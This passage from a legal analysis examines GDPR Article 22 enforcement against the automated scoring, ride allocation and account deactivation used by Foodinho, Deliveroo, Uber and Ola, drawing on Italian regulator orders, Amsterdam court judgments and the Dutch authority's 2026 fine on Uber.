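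The Garante opened both investigations on its own initiative and sent inspectors to the companies' offices in June and July 2019. The inspectors examined the live systems and obtained information on how the algorithms worked. Claimants in civil courts seldom get such access, as people suing SCHUFA found when they had to prove how a lender had used their scores. The Spanish and British authorities, which oversaw the parent companies, agreed that the Garante could handle the cases because the riders worked only in Italy, under contracts with the Italian companies.

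### How riders earned priority

Foodinho's riders booked one-hour slots in a weekly calendar. The company used past orders and no-shows to estimate how many riders it would need each hour, and opened that many places. Riders with a high "excellence score" saw the calendar before the others. Foodinho kept some places for a second round open to everyone, but did not specify how many.

Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) describes how the software computed each rider's score from their last 50 orders. Work during high-demand hours made up 35% of the score, but it counted only if the rider had chosen at least five such slots in seven consecutive days. "Productivity", which depended on checking in on time and accepting orders within 30 seconds, made up another 35%. The number of orders delivered made up 10%, customers' ratings 15% and merchants' ratings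 5%. Ratings could lower the score but not raise it.

A rider who could never work at busy times therefore lost 35 points out of 100, even if she accepted every order immediately and nobody complained about her. A low score could also lead to another low score, because a rider who saw the calendar after the busy hours had filled could not earn the points she needed to see it earlier the following week.

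Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) describes a simpler method at Deliveroo. Booking for the following week's sessions opened to each rider on Monday at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00, depending on two statistics from the previous 14 days. The first was the share of booked sessions the rider had attended, and one second online counted as attendance. The second was the number of sessions the rider had worked at the "super-peak", between 19:00 and 21:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. A rider who took one weekend off therefore missed three of the six super-peak evenings in that period. Refusing an order did not affect either statistic.

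Once riders were at work, a second algorithm assigned the orders. Glovo's was called Jarvis and Deliveroo's was called Frank. Both used the locations of the rider, the restaurant and the customer, and the rider's type of vehicle. The Garante found that neither company had fully explained its algorithm.

### Why a missed slot is a significant effect

Deliveroo argued that Article 22 did not apply because priority booking only limited a rider's chance of getting her preferred times and places, which was at most a minor inconvenience. Foodinho said that its score only determined priority when more riders wanted a slot than were needed.

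The Garante replied that slots ran out as riders with priority booked them. The score therefore gave or denied riders access to work, which affected them significantly even if they kept their accounts. Suppose 100 riders want to work on Saturday evening and there are 60 slots. If 45 high scorers book first, the other 55 compete for 15 slots, so only about one in four of them gets a slot. Foodinho paid per delivery, so a rider without a slot would earn nothing from it that evening.

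This reasoning is persuasive, particularly because the same disadvantage could recur every week. But it rests on how the systems worked rather than on figures for the hours or income that low-scoring riders lost. A stricter judge might also ask whether a rider could have worked for a rival platform, as the Nuremberg court asked whether a person who was refused a contract could find another on the market.

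The Garante's case on order allocation is weaker. It reasoned that unless Deliveroo distributed orders at random, its algorithm must use priority criteria based on the data it had collected. But choosing the nearest rider is also a priority criterion, and it says little about how well she works. The Garante could answer that the GDPR's definition of profiling covers the analysis of a person's location and movements. Missing one order is trivial, but an algorithm that regularly passes someone over can reduce her pay as much as a lost slot. (Dutch judges considered the allocation of rides in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers.)

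### Human settings and human review

Foodinho also argued that its decisions were not solely automated, since people had chosen the parameters and could adjust them. The Garante rejected this argument. People set the parameters of every scoring system, so Article 22 would hardly ever apply if that made a decision not solely automated. Staff could correct a score after a rider complained about a bad rating, but ratings were only one of many kinds of data the system used. Foodinho told riders in its privacy notice that it took no automated decisions.

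The Garante did accept that both platforms could rely on the contract exception. It treated the automated decisions as necessary for performing the riders' contracts, without examining whether people could have made them with reasonable effort, a test that the Austrian judges later proposed in the Universal Versand case. Ranking riders for sessions can hardly have been indispensable, since Deliveroo abandoned priority booking in Italy on 3 November 2020 and carried on delivering food.

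Because the exception applied, the platforms could keep using their software, but they had to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). Foodinho said riders could use a chat, an email address and a help desk to contest decisions. The Garante found no evidence that these channels served that purpose or that riders knew they could use them for it. It concluded that both companies had breached Article 22(3).

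### What the companies had to change

The Garante gave each platform 60 days to set up appropriate measures for riders to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest automated decisions. Within the same 60 days, the platforms had to correct their privacy notices, carry out the impact assessments they had omitted, and set proper limits on how long they kept data. Deliveroo also had to explain how it currently assigned orders and what it was doing with the statistics from its old booking system.

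Two further orders required the companies to check periodically that their algorithms' results were correct and accurate, and to introduce safeguards against improper or discriminatory use of ratings. The companies had 60 days to start this work and another 90 to finish it. They had to repeat the check on ratings whenever they changed how ratings entered the score. The safeguards matter because a customer who dislikes a rider's accent can give her a thumbs down, and the software would then offer her fewer hours of work.

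The Garante also enforced Italian labour law through these orders. Foodinho recorded riders' positions every 15 seconds, and Deliveroo every 12. A 1970 statute required both companies to have an agreement with worker representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate for tools that allow such monitoring. Another provision, in force since November 2019, forbids platforms from excluding riders or reducing their work opportunities for declining jobs. Foodinho's productivity component was hard to reconcile with this rule because riders lost points for refusing orders.

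An order of this kind covers many more people than a typical judgment for one claimant. The regional court in Bamberg barred SCHUFA from automatically scoring a claimant, but the company could go on scoring everyone else. The Garante's orders covered all 18,684 riders registered with Foodinho at the time of the inspection and about 8,000 at Deliveroo, none of whom had to sue. However, the orders did not compensate individual riders for lost shifts or decide whether their scores were right, both of which a court can do.

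The Garante also left the redesign to the companies. It did not prohibit any component of the score, set its weight or say how many reviewers a platform needed. This avoids having a regulator run a delivery business, but a company can claim to comply while changing little. (EU legislators later put more detailed duties into their rules on platform work.)

A court can also examine a whole system if the claim calls for it. Nardocci (2021) notes that on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's booking platform discriminatory, the first such ruling by a national judge. The Garante drew on that ruling seven months later. By then Deliveroo had dropped the system, which the Garante counted in the company's favour when it set the fine. Deliveroo could also halve the fine by paying within the time allowed for an appeal.

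### Foodinho goes to court

Foodinho challenged its €2.6 million fine before the court in Milan, which annulled it entirely as excessive. The fine was 7.29% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*. That implies a turnover of about €35.7 million, 4% of which is just over €1.4 million.

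The Garante appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which ruled on 22 September 2023. The official summary in Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 27189 del 22 settembre 2023* (2023) describes the percentage of turnover as a further and distinct limit. This fits the wording of Article 83, under which the percentage can raise the €20 million cap but not lower it. Foodinho's maximum was therefore €20 million. A fine below the maximum can still be disproportionate, but not merely because it exceeds 4% of turnover.

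The court also held that a judge who finds a fine excessive may change the amount as well as annul it. The Garante won on two grounds and the case went back for a new decision, according to the commentary *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*. A judge who thinks €2.6 million is too much therefore no longer has to either uphold the full fine or annul it.

Foodinho also argued in its defence that its parent owned and ran the platform. It had told the inspectors in 2019 that it could not modify the algorithm that assigned orders, and its written defence of 2021 said that assessing the app's risks was the parent's job. The Garante held Foodinho responsible because it used the platform to manage its riders, decided why and how to process some of their data, and appeared as the controller in its agreement with the parent. The Corte di Cassazione treated how independent an Italian company is from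 a foreign parent as a question of fact. A subsidiary therefore cannot escape responsibility just because its parent owns the software, but a company with less control may not be responsible.

### The inspectors return

On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a road accident while making a delivery in Florence. Newspapers reported that the company had then disconnected his account, and the Garante opened a new investigation. Foodinho replied that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then mistakenly sent him a standard deactivation message. The employee had selected "other" as the reason because the menu did not include death.

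The excellence score differed from the one the inspectors had seen in 2019. Its weights varied by city, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records those for Florence.

| Component | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Merchants' ratings | 5% | None |
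| Productivity, including check-in and quick acceptance | 35% | None |
| Missed slots | Counted through check-in | 5% |

Foodinho said that passing an order back no longer affected a rider's score, which removed one of the main objections to the old version. But customers' ratings now counted for more than twice as much, so any prejudice in them could do more harm. The number of deliveries, which depends on a rider getting slots, counted for more than four times as much.

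The new score also depended on the other riders in the same city. If their results ranged from 4 to 5, the software rescaled them to a range of 0 to 5, so a 4.2 became a 1. A rider's score could therefore fall because her colleagues improved, even if she worked as before.

Foodinho complied with the 2021 order only partially and late, at best. On 18 May 2023, about 21 months after the deadline for correcting its notices, it adopted a dedicated notice on the logic of the score and slot allocation. In December 2023 it still maintained that it did not have to assess the impact of the score, although the Garante had ordered an assessment more than two years earlier. It was contesting the 2021 decision in court throughout this time, and asked the Garante to suspend the new case until that dispute was over.

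It also repeated that no decision was fully automated, because staff often intervened, for example by adding places to a slot by hand. This is a poor argument, because adding places helps whoever is next in the queue without anyone checking whether a particular rider deserved her position in it.

Human involvement was more plausible when Foodinho closed accounts. It suspended an accused rider's account and gave the rider six days to respond. Staff reviewed any reply, and if none came, the company sent a termination letter. In 2022 it deactivated 6,369 accounts, or about 17 a day. Foodinho relied on an expert report to show that people were involved, but conceded that the inspectors had found a higher average number of deactivations than the report had considered.

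Foodinho also blocked 53,861 accounts that year, for reasons such as expired documents or too much undeposited cash. The first notice went out automatically, and staff checked the rider's documents only before lifting the block, so a rider with a valid document could lose work before anyone looked at her case. Faults in the facial recognition software created a similar risk, because the system recorded a failed identity check when the app crashed.

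The Garante's office charged Foodinho in October 2023 with breaching Article 22 again, along with the rules on transparency, impact assessments, biometric data and platform work. In November 2024, the Garante fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the company had tracked riders after working hours, and that the Garante banned further use of their facial recognition data and issued other orders. The second fine was nearly twice as large as the first, but so was the number of riders, so both fines came to roughly €140 per rider.

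## Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court themselves, unlike the Italian delivery riders. From 2020 they brought a series of claims in Amsterdam about software that assigned them rides, set fares, estimated their risk of committing fraud and, at Uber, led to account closures. In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's staff had properly reviewed those closures. Two years later the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown proper review for three of the four drivers.

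### British drivers and a Dutch company

The first case began in July 2020, when British drivers asked the court to make Uber hand over their data. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said they wanted to prove that Uber acted as their employer, and to do so they needed to know everything Uber knew about them and how its algorithms used that information. Whether someone is an employee depends partly on how much control the company has over them, so evidence that software directed and disciplined the drivers would have helped their case. Uber replied that it had answered the drivers' earlier requests and heard nothing more until they sued.

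The drivers sued in the Netherlands because Uber and Ola controlled their data from there. Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, explains that the drivers' employment relationship was with Uber's London company, as the UK Supreme Court had recently confirmed, but that the app belonged to the Dutch parent, Uber B.V. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever the people whose data they process live, so Brexit did not prevent the claims. Uber argued that drivers from Britain and Portugal could not bring these complaints in Amsterdam, and that requesting data as part of a joint campaign abused the GDPR. The district court rejected both arguments, as TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* reports.

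The drivers were supported by a British trade union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), and by Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won the UK Supreme Court case against Uber, led the action. The disputes reached the Court of Appeal as three cases with 13 claimants, and the court decided all three on 4 April 2023.

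| Judgment | Claimants | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 | Four Uber drivers | Deactivation for suspected fraud |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 | Six Uber drivers | Access to data, including the logic of ride matching, upfront pricing and average ratings |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804 | Three Ola drivers | Access to data, including the logic of the fraud probability score, the earnings profile and ride allocation |

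### Reinstatement by default

Six other drivers, five British and one Dutch, at first won a bigger victory. The district court held that Uber had closed their accounts through decisions based solely on automated processing, annulled those decisions under Article 22 and gave Uber one week to restore the accounts. It also ordered Uber to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the ruling to 14 April 2021, but lecture slides by the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022) give 24 February.

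The ruling has little weight as a precedent because Uber did not appear. A Dutch court that hears only one side grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so nobody tested whether people had taken part in the decisions. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said it had learned of the case only the week before it commented. On 11 March 2021, in a case that Uber did defend, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about the human review of deactivations.

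### Matching, pricing and ratings

Uber's matching system groups nearby drivers and passengers and works out the best pairings within each group. Uber said the system used location, direction of travel, traffic, geography, estimated time to reach the passenger and the drivers' own preferences. It also stopped matching a driver with any passenger who had given that driver a one-star rating.

The two sides argued mainly about how this system affected drivers. The district court thought the system obviously had some influence on how Uber and a driver carried out their agreement, but that the drivers had not shown this influence was significant, so they had no right to an explanation of the system's logic. The Court of Appeal disagreed. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers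 as automated decisions, and required the companies to explain them.

The appeal court's view of matching is the more realistic one when considering a driver's week rather than a single ride. If the system sends one driver to passengers who are on average four minutes further away than a colleague's, that driver spends an extra 80 minutes driving to passengers over 20 rides a day. The drivers struggled in 2021 because, to prove such a difference, they would have needed data about other drivers' rides, which Uber held.

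Upfront pricing, in which Uber's software calculates the fare, has a more direct effect on income. If it lowers pay by €1 a ride, a driver who completes 100 rides a week for 46 weeks loses €4,600 a year. The freedom to decline a badly paid ride, which Uber could cite in its defence, is of little use to a driver who cannot compare prices before accepting. Uber did not allow drivers to manipulate the app to see which rides were more expensive before accepting them, and it accused some of the deactivated drivers of doing so.

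Passengers rate individual trips, and the software averages their ratings. This does not count as human review, because a passenger who gives two stars decides nothing about the driver's work and cannot correct the result. In 2021 the district court ordered Uber to disclose the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers. These ratings let a driver see where a low average comes from. The appeal added information about what Uber does with that average, which the individual ratings do not show.

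The form of the data mattered too. Uber had supplied some of the information as PDF files, which are awkward to analyse or move to another service. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Court of Appeal held that a PDF was not the "structured, common, and machine-readable" format that the GDPR requires when people want to take their data elsewhere. It gave Uber one month to comply with the drivers' requests, on pain of a penalty. (WageIndicator's database gives the two Uber judgments each other's numbers.)

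### Ola's scores and deductions

Ola calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver. In 2021 the district court ordered Ola to give drivers access to the information it had used to create both, along with anonymised passenger ratings, according to Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam*. The drivers obtained less information about the logic behind the calculations. The court rejected their request for all their personal data as too general.

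The drivers also failed to show that the earnings profile, the ride allocation system or the software that looked for irregularities affected them significantly. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the court accepted that these systems influenced drivers' behaviour to some extent but did not think this was enough.

One of Ola's systems did meet the test in 2021. The software automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The court found this significant because the deduction affected the driver's rights under the contract with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the "main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision", so that the driver could understand the deduction and check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues, who had expected the provisions to have no practical effect,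 believed this was the first time a court in Europe had ordered such an explanation under the GDPR.

The district court's distinction between deductions and ride allocation is easy to apply, but it doesn't reflect how much money drivers lose. A €10 deduction takes money the driver has already earned and has a contractual right to. A driver who gets fewer or worse rides may lose far more, but has no right to any particular ride.

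On appeal, the drivers won most of what they asked for. The Court of Appeal treated Ola's fraud probability score as an automated decision eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Unlike in SCHUFA, the same company calculated the score and used it.

### What two employees in Kraków did

The deactivation case depended on whether Uber's decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. Four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber suspected drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app. The four denied the accusations, and nobody had reported them to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*.

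According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and sent a signal to its operational risk team in Kraków. Uber said its internal protocols required the team to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information, and to confirm or rule out fraud. It also said two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

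Uber's description contains nearly everything that regulators asked for in their 2018 guidelines. The employees could reject what the software flagged as suspicious, and they had to consider evidence from other sources. The district court concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention" without examining any evidence of what the two employees did in these four cases. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and Gellert and colleagues explain that the drivers had not contested Uber's description. Gellert and colleagues thought the case clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

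Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange complained that the ruling made workers prove a decision was automated before they could demand transparency about it. The complaint is fair, because a driver who receives a standard message about fraud cannot tell whether anyone in Kraków opened the file. The drivers could still have disputed Uber's account and asked the company for evidence.

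The appeal judges found that Uber had described its procedure but had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. Uber did not show that it had contacted the three or let them respond. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which employees had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which carries Worker Info Exchange's statement, adds that Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

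The effect on the drivers was easier to establish, because they could no longer work through the app and Uber had ended their contracts. The decisions therefore had legal effects as well as significant practical ones, and Uber had infringed Article 22. Uber's privacy notice from the period also weakened the company's defence, because it listed deactivating users involved in fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

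The fourth driver (plaintiff 3 in the judgment) lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision. Uber's message to this driver had also described the conduct behind the deactivation, while the other three received no details.

A conversation with the driver is useful but imperfect evidence of human review. An experienced fraud analyst can carefully compare location records and payment accounts without calling anyone, and may find proof that no explanation could rebut. Another employee may interview a driver flagged by the software and never seriously consider clearing them. The interview matters mostly because a driver can supply facts that the software lacks, such as a relative's use of the same phone to book a ride. If Uber's employees had carefully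 reviewed cases without interviews, Uber could have produced their notes, or figures on how many flagged drivers they had cleared.

Zwenneblog (2023) asks whether the judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. Dutch law normally requires a party that relies on facts to prove them, and the drivers relied on the claim that the decisions were automated. The judgment can also be read more narrowly, as finding Uber's answer inadequate without shifting the burden to Uber. The drivers had good reason to doubt that anyone had looked at their cases, and Uber, which had all the records, gave only a general description in response. The Nuremberg court later refused to require even this much of credit agencies, but they have a better excuse than Uber, which could ask its own employees.

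Instructions and planned controls satisfied the Austrian court in the jobseeker case but did not convince the judges in Amsterdam. The two results are compatible because the Austrian court could judge only a design. Uber had already closed the drivers' accounts, so if two people had examined each file, there should have been some trace of it.

The "draws strongly" test might have helped the fourth driver if the SCHUFA ruling had come earlier. An interview shows that a person took part, but Uber's team could still have treated the fraud signal as decisive. A Dutch court that applied the test within a single organisation, as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has done, would have to ask what the interview changed.

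In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. It warned against symbolic intervention and noted that time pressure or an unclear interface can influence what a reviewer decides. Such conditions can make a review symbolic even if the reviewer is competent and has full authority, and Uber's description of its protocols did not address them. The authority later fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about drivers.

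### Who gets an explanation, and how much

The drivers lost one argument that affects many people outside ride-hailing. Article 15(1)(h) mentions automated decision-making under Article 22 and requires meaningful information about its logic "at least in those cases". The Court of Appeal confined the whole provision to Article 22 decisions. Someone affected by an algorithm through a human decision-maker therefore has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the algorithm works.

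Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments. The court conceded that the Dutch text, taken literally, could also cover partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French versions. Metikoš replies that those versions are just as ambiguous, since "at least in those cases" can refer to automated decision-making in general. The court also cited the 2018 guidelines, which say that people have this right for solely automated decisions but do not rule it out for others. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated.

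Metikoš accepts that the court's position is understandable, given how badly the provision is drafted. In practice, however, the position lets a company avoid explaining its software by having an employee take part in the decision. Interviewing the fourth driver took Uber little effort and defeated that driver's claims under both Article 22 and Article 15. But an interview, unlike a later explanation, gives a driver a chance to answer the accusation while the account is still open.

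For decisions that fell under Article 22, the court required fairly detailed disclosure. In the deactivation case it ordered Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case it held that the information must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued that Article 15 required only a general account of the system. The Dutch judges required more than that, as did the CJEU in 2025.

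The meaning of "aggregate" is open to dispute. For example, Uber might tell a driver that cancelled rides counted for more than unusual routes in its fraud checks. This helps explain how the system works, but to contest the accusation, the driver also needs to know which rides looked suspicious. Read together with the requirement that the driver understand the reasons, the order should cover that information too.

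### Trade secrets and the fear of helping cheats

Both companies objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and show dishonest drivers how to get around the fraud checks. The Court of Appeal rejected these defences. It noted that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits the right to a copy of one's data and does not mention the right to information about automated decisions. Dutch law has a broader exception that lets a company refuse an access request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect others. The court found that withholding everything was not necessary or proportionate, because the companies could have withheld only the sensitive details.

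Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, adds that the court weighed secrecy against the harm to workers from unexplained dismissals and penalties. This balancing matters more than the technical point about copies because the CJEU has also told courts to weigh trade secrets case by case.

The security argument is the stronger of the companies' two objections. If Uber disclosed that its software flagged drivers after, say, five cancelled rides in an hour, a cheat would stop at four. But Uber could list the rides that led to an accusation without publishing the threshold. This would let honest drivers check the rides against phone records or receipts without telling cheats much they didn't already know. Uber had told three of the drivers nothing specific, which made its refusal hard to defend as proportionate.

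### €4,000 a day

Two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, went back to the district court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had still not given them all the required information about their dismissals. The judge called this failure "serious". By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, with another €4,000 for each further day and no upper limit, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

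Uber again argued that it had to protect trade secrets. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, it also said that the software had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that a human team had reviewed the decisions. The Court of Appeal had addressed Uber's arguments about trade secrets and human review six months earlier. If the circumstances were specific, Uber should have been able to explain them to the two drivers.

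Dutch penalty payments go to the claimants, so the order gave the drivers money as well as leverage. The pressure on Uber was modest, since €4,000 a day comes to €1.46 million a year. It is unclear whether the two drivers ever received an explanation that satisfied the order. CK, the Austrian phone customer, had a similar experience with a final judgment that did not produce the information it required.

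Access requests did produce data on rides, which is now evidence in a larger case. In 2026 the foundation Stichting WIE International brought a collective action in the Netherlands against Uber B.V. and its American parent. The claim, summarised in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers everyone who has driven for Uber since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22, and asks the court to stop both and award compensation.

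This goes beyond the 2023 access judgments, which concerned what Uber had to tell drivers about these systems, not whether it could use them. The foundation says no exception applies. Uber will probably rely on the contract exception, as the Italian delivery platforms did successfully. It would have a good case for matching, because no team of employees could pair thousands of drivers and passengers within seconds. It is harder to see why the contract would require Uber to use a driver's personal data to calculate the pay for each ride.

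The foundation also offers the kind of figures that the drivers lacked in 2021. Oxera, an economic consultancy commissioned by the foundation, estimated that the automated decisions had reduced hourly earnings for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, 66.7% had lost an average of £5,337. Oxera made these preliminary estimates for one side in a lawsuit, and Uber will probably contest how it separated the effect of the software from other changes in the market. The averages also leave out the drivers who did not lose income, about half of those in the Dutch dataset. But a loss of several thousand euros a year would be difficult to dismiss as insignificant, even if no single ride made much difference.

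## The fine of nearly €825 million on Uber

Uber and its drivers argued in the Amsterdam courts over whether employees had done more than a symbolic review before closing accounts. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined a different group of account blocks and found that no employee had taken part in them. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber B.V. and its American parent €824,990,000, and announced the fine four days later. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

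### One French complaint, three Dutch fines

The case began with 171 French drivers, led by Brahim Ben Ali and supported by PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps. The association's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), describes its early research, which suggested that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or a chance to appeal.

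The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on the drivers' behalf. PersonalData.IO dates the complaint to 2019, but the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives 2020 and reports that the Ligue supplemented it in 2021. The complaint covered what Uber told drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automated decisions to disconnect them.

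Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the AP took over as lead authority. It opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The CNIL helped analyse the evidence and reviewed the draft decision.

The AP dealt with the complaint in three parts. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million, mainly for obstructing drivers' requests for their data and being unclear about how long it kept that data. In July 2024 it fined Uber another €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. The 2026 fine, the third, brings the total to almost €1.125 billion.

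The third part took five years and four months from the start of the investigation. The AP accepts that Uber had stopped the violations before the decision. The AP was punishing Uber for past conduct, whereas Italy's authority had ordered Foodinho to change a system that was still running.

### What the software did

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. The AP held that all these deactivations were automated decisions prohibited by Article 22, and that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them.

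The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Software can misread a detour because the location data show that the driver took the longer road, but may not show that the passenger asked for it or that police had closed the shorter one.

The AP objected to Uber's software suspending drivers, who lost their income before anyone had looked at their cases. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions "first". The AP did not find that software alone had permanently closed accounts for fraud. Uber says that people always reviewed those closures, as it had told the Amsterdam courts. Uber's procedure therefore seems to have had two stages, with software suspending the driver immediately and employees deciding later whether to close the account. The Amsterdam appeal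 concerned the later stage.

Uber's best legal argument is probably that the fraud suspensions did not significantly affect drivers, since it says they were usually brief. A driver who cannot log in for 20 minutes on a quiet afternoon loses very little, but one who is blocked from Friday evening until Monday may lose the best-paid hours of her week while still paying for her car. The AP reasoned that a blocked driver cannot give rides or earn anything through Uber. That is true of even a short block, so a court may want to know how long these blocks typically lasted.

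Uber could also argue that it needed automatic suspensions to perform its contracts with drivers, because a fraudster can keep collecting fares while an employee reviews the case. The contract exception is easier to defend for suspected fraud than for low ratings, because when a rating has been low for weeks, a person has time to examine it before the driver loses access. But even if the exception applied, Uber would have owed suspended drivers a human review on request, and a review of a three-day suspension would have to finish within those three days to help the driver.

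The finding on information is harder to assess because Uber's privacy notice had mentioned automated deactivation for fraud, but Article 13 requires more than a mention. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) interprets the AP's position to mean that a message telling a driver that Uber has deactivated her account is not enough. Drivers who don't know that software made a decision are unlikely to ask for a person to review it. AP research published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right.

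### Why 126 is not the number of people affected

Uber called the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and a chance to appeal. It also told Reuters that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

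That figure covers only one year and one of the reasons for blocking drivers. It leaves out fraud suspensions and, apparently, temporary blocks for low ratings. The AP's findings cover all of these over about four years. If 2021 was typical, Uber deactivated around 500 drivers for low ratings over that period, but it may not have been, because of the pandemic.

Temporary blocks are probably much more common than permanent ones. In 2022, Foodinho imposed more than eight blocks for each deactivation. That ratio cannot be applied to Uber, which had different rules and a different business, but it shows how much a count of permanent deactivations can omit. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the AP has not published a total either. The number of complainants, 171, is no substitute, because they were all French and objected to several of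 Uber's practices.

The AP and Uber also disagree about whether software permanently deactivated drivers. The AP found that it did so to some drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, however, reports that Uber *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This sounds like an admission that it once did, but it is a journalist's paraphrase and may not match what Uber said.

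Uber's own figure of 126 cases from 2021 should make this dispute easier to resolve. If employees decided those cases, there should be records of who opened each file, when, and what they looked at. A court could read all the records in a few days. It could also check whether the employees ever let a driver with equally low ratings stay on the platform.

### How large is €825 million?

Sterling reports that the AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR's 4% ceiling was therefore about €1.78 billion. Whether the fine looks moderate or enormous depends on the comparison. The table uses the two available driver counts. Uber's is 126, and *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations* gives about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of the breaches behind the 2023 fine.

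| Compared with | The fine comes to |
|---|---|
| Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 | 1.85%, or just under seven days of sales |
| The legal maximum | 46% |
| All Uber drivers in Europe (about 120,000) | About €6,900 per driver |
| Drivers deactivated for low ratings in 2021 (126) | About €6.5 million per driver |

Foodinho's fines came to roughly €140 per rider, so by that measure the AP treated Uber about fifty times more harshly. But Uber's fine was a smaller share of annual turnover than Foodinho's first fine, which was 7.29%.

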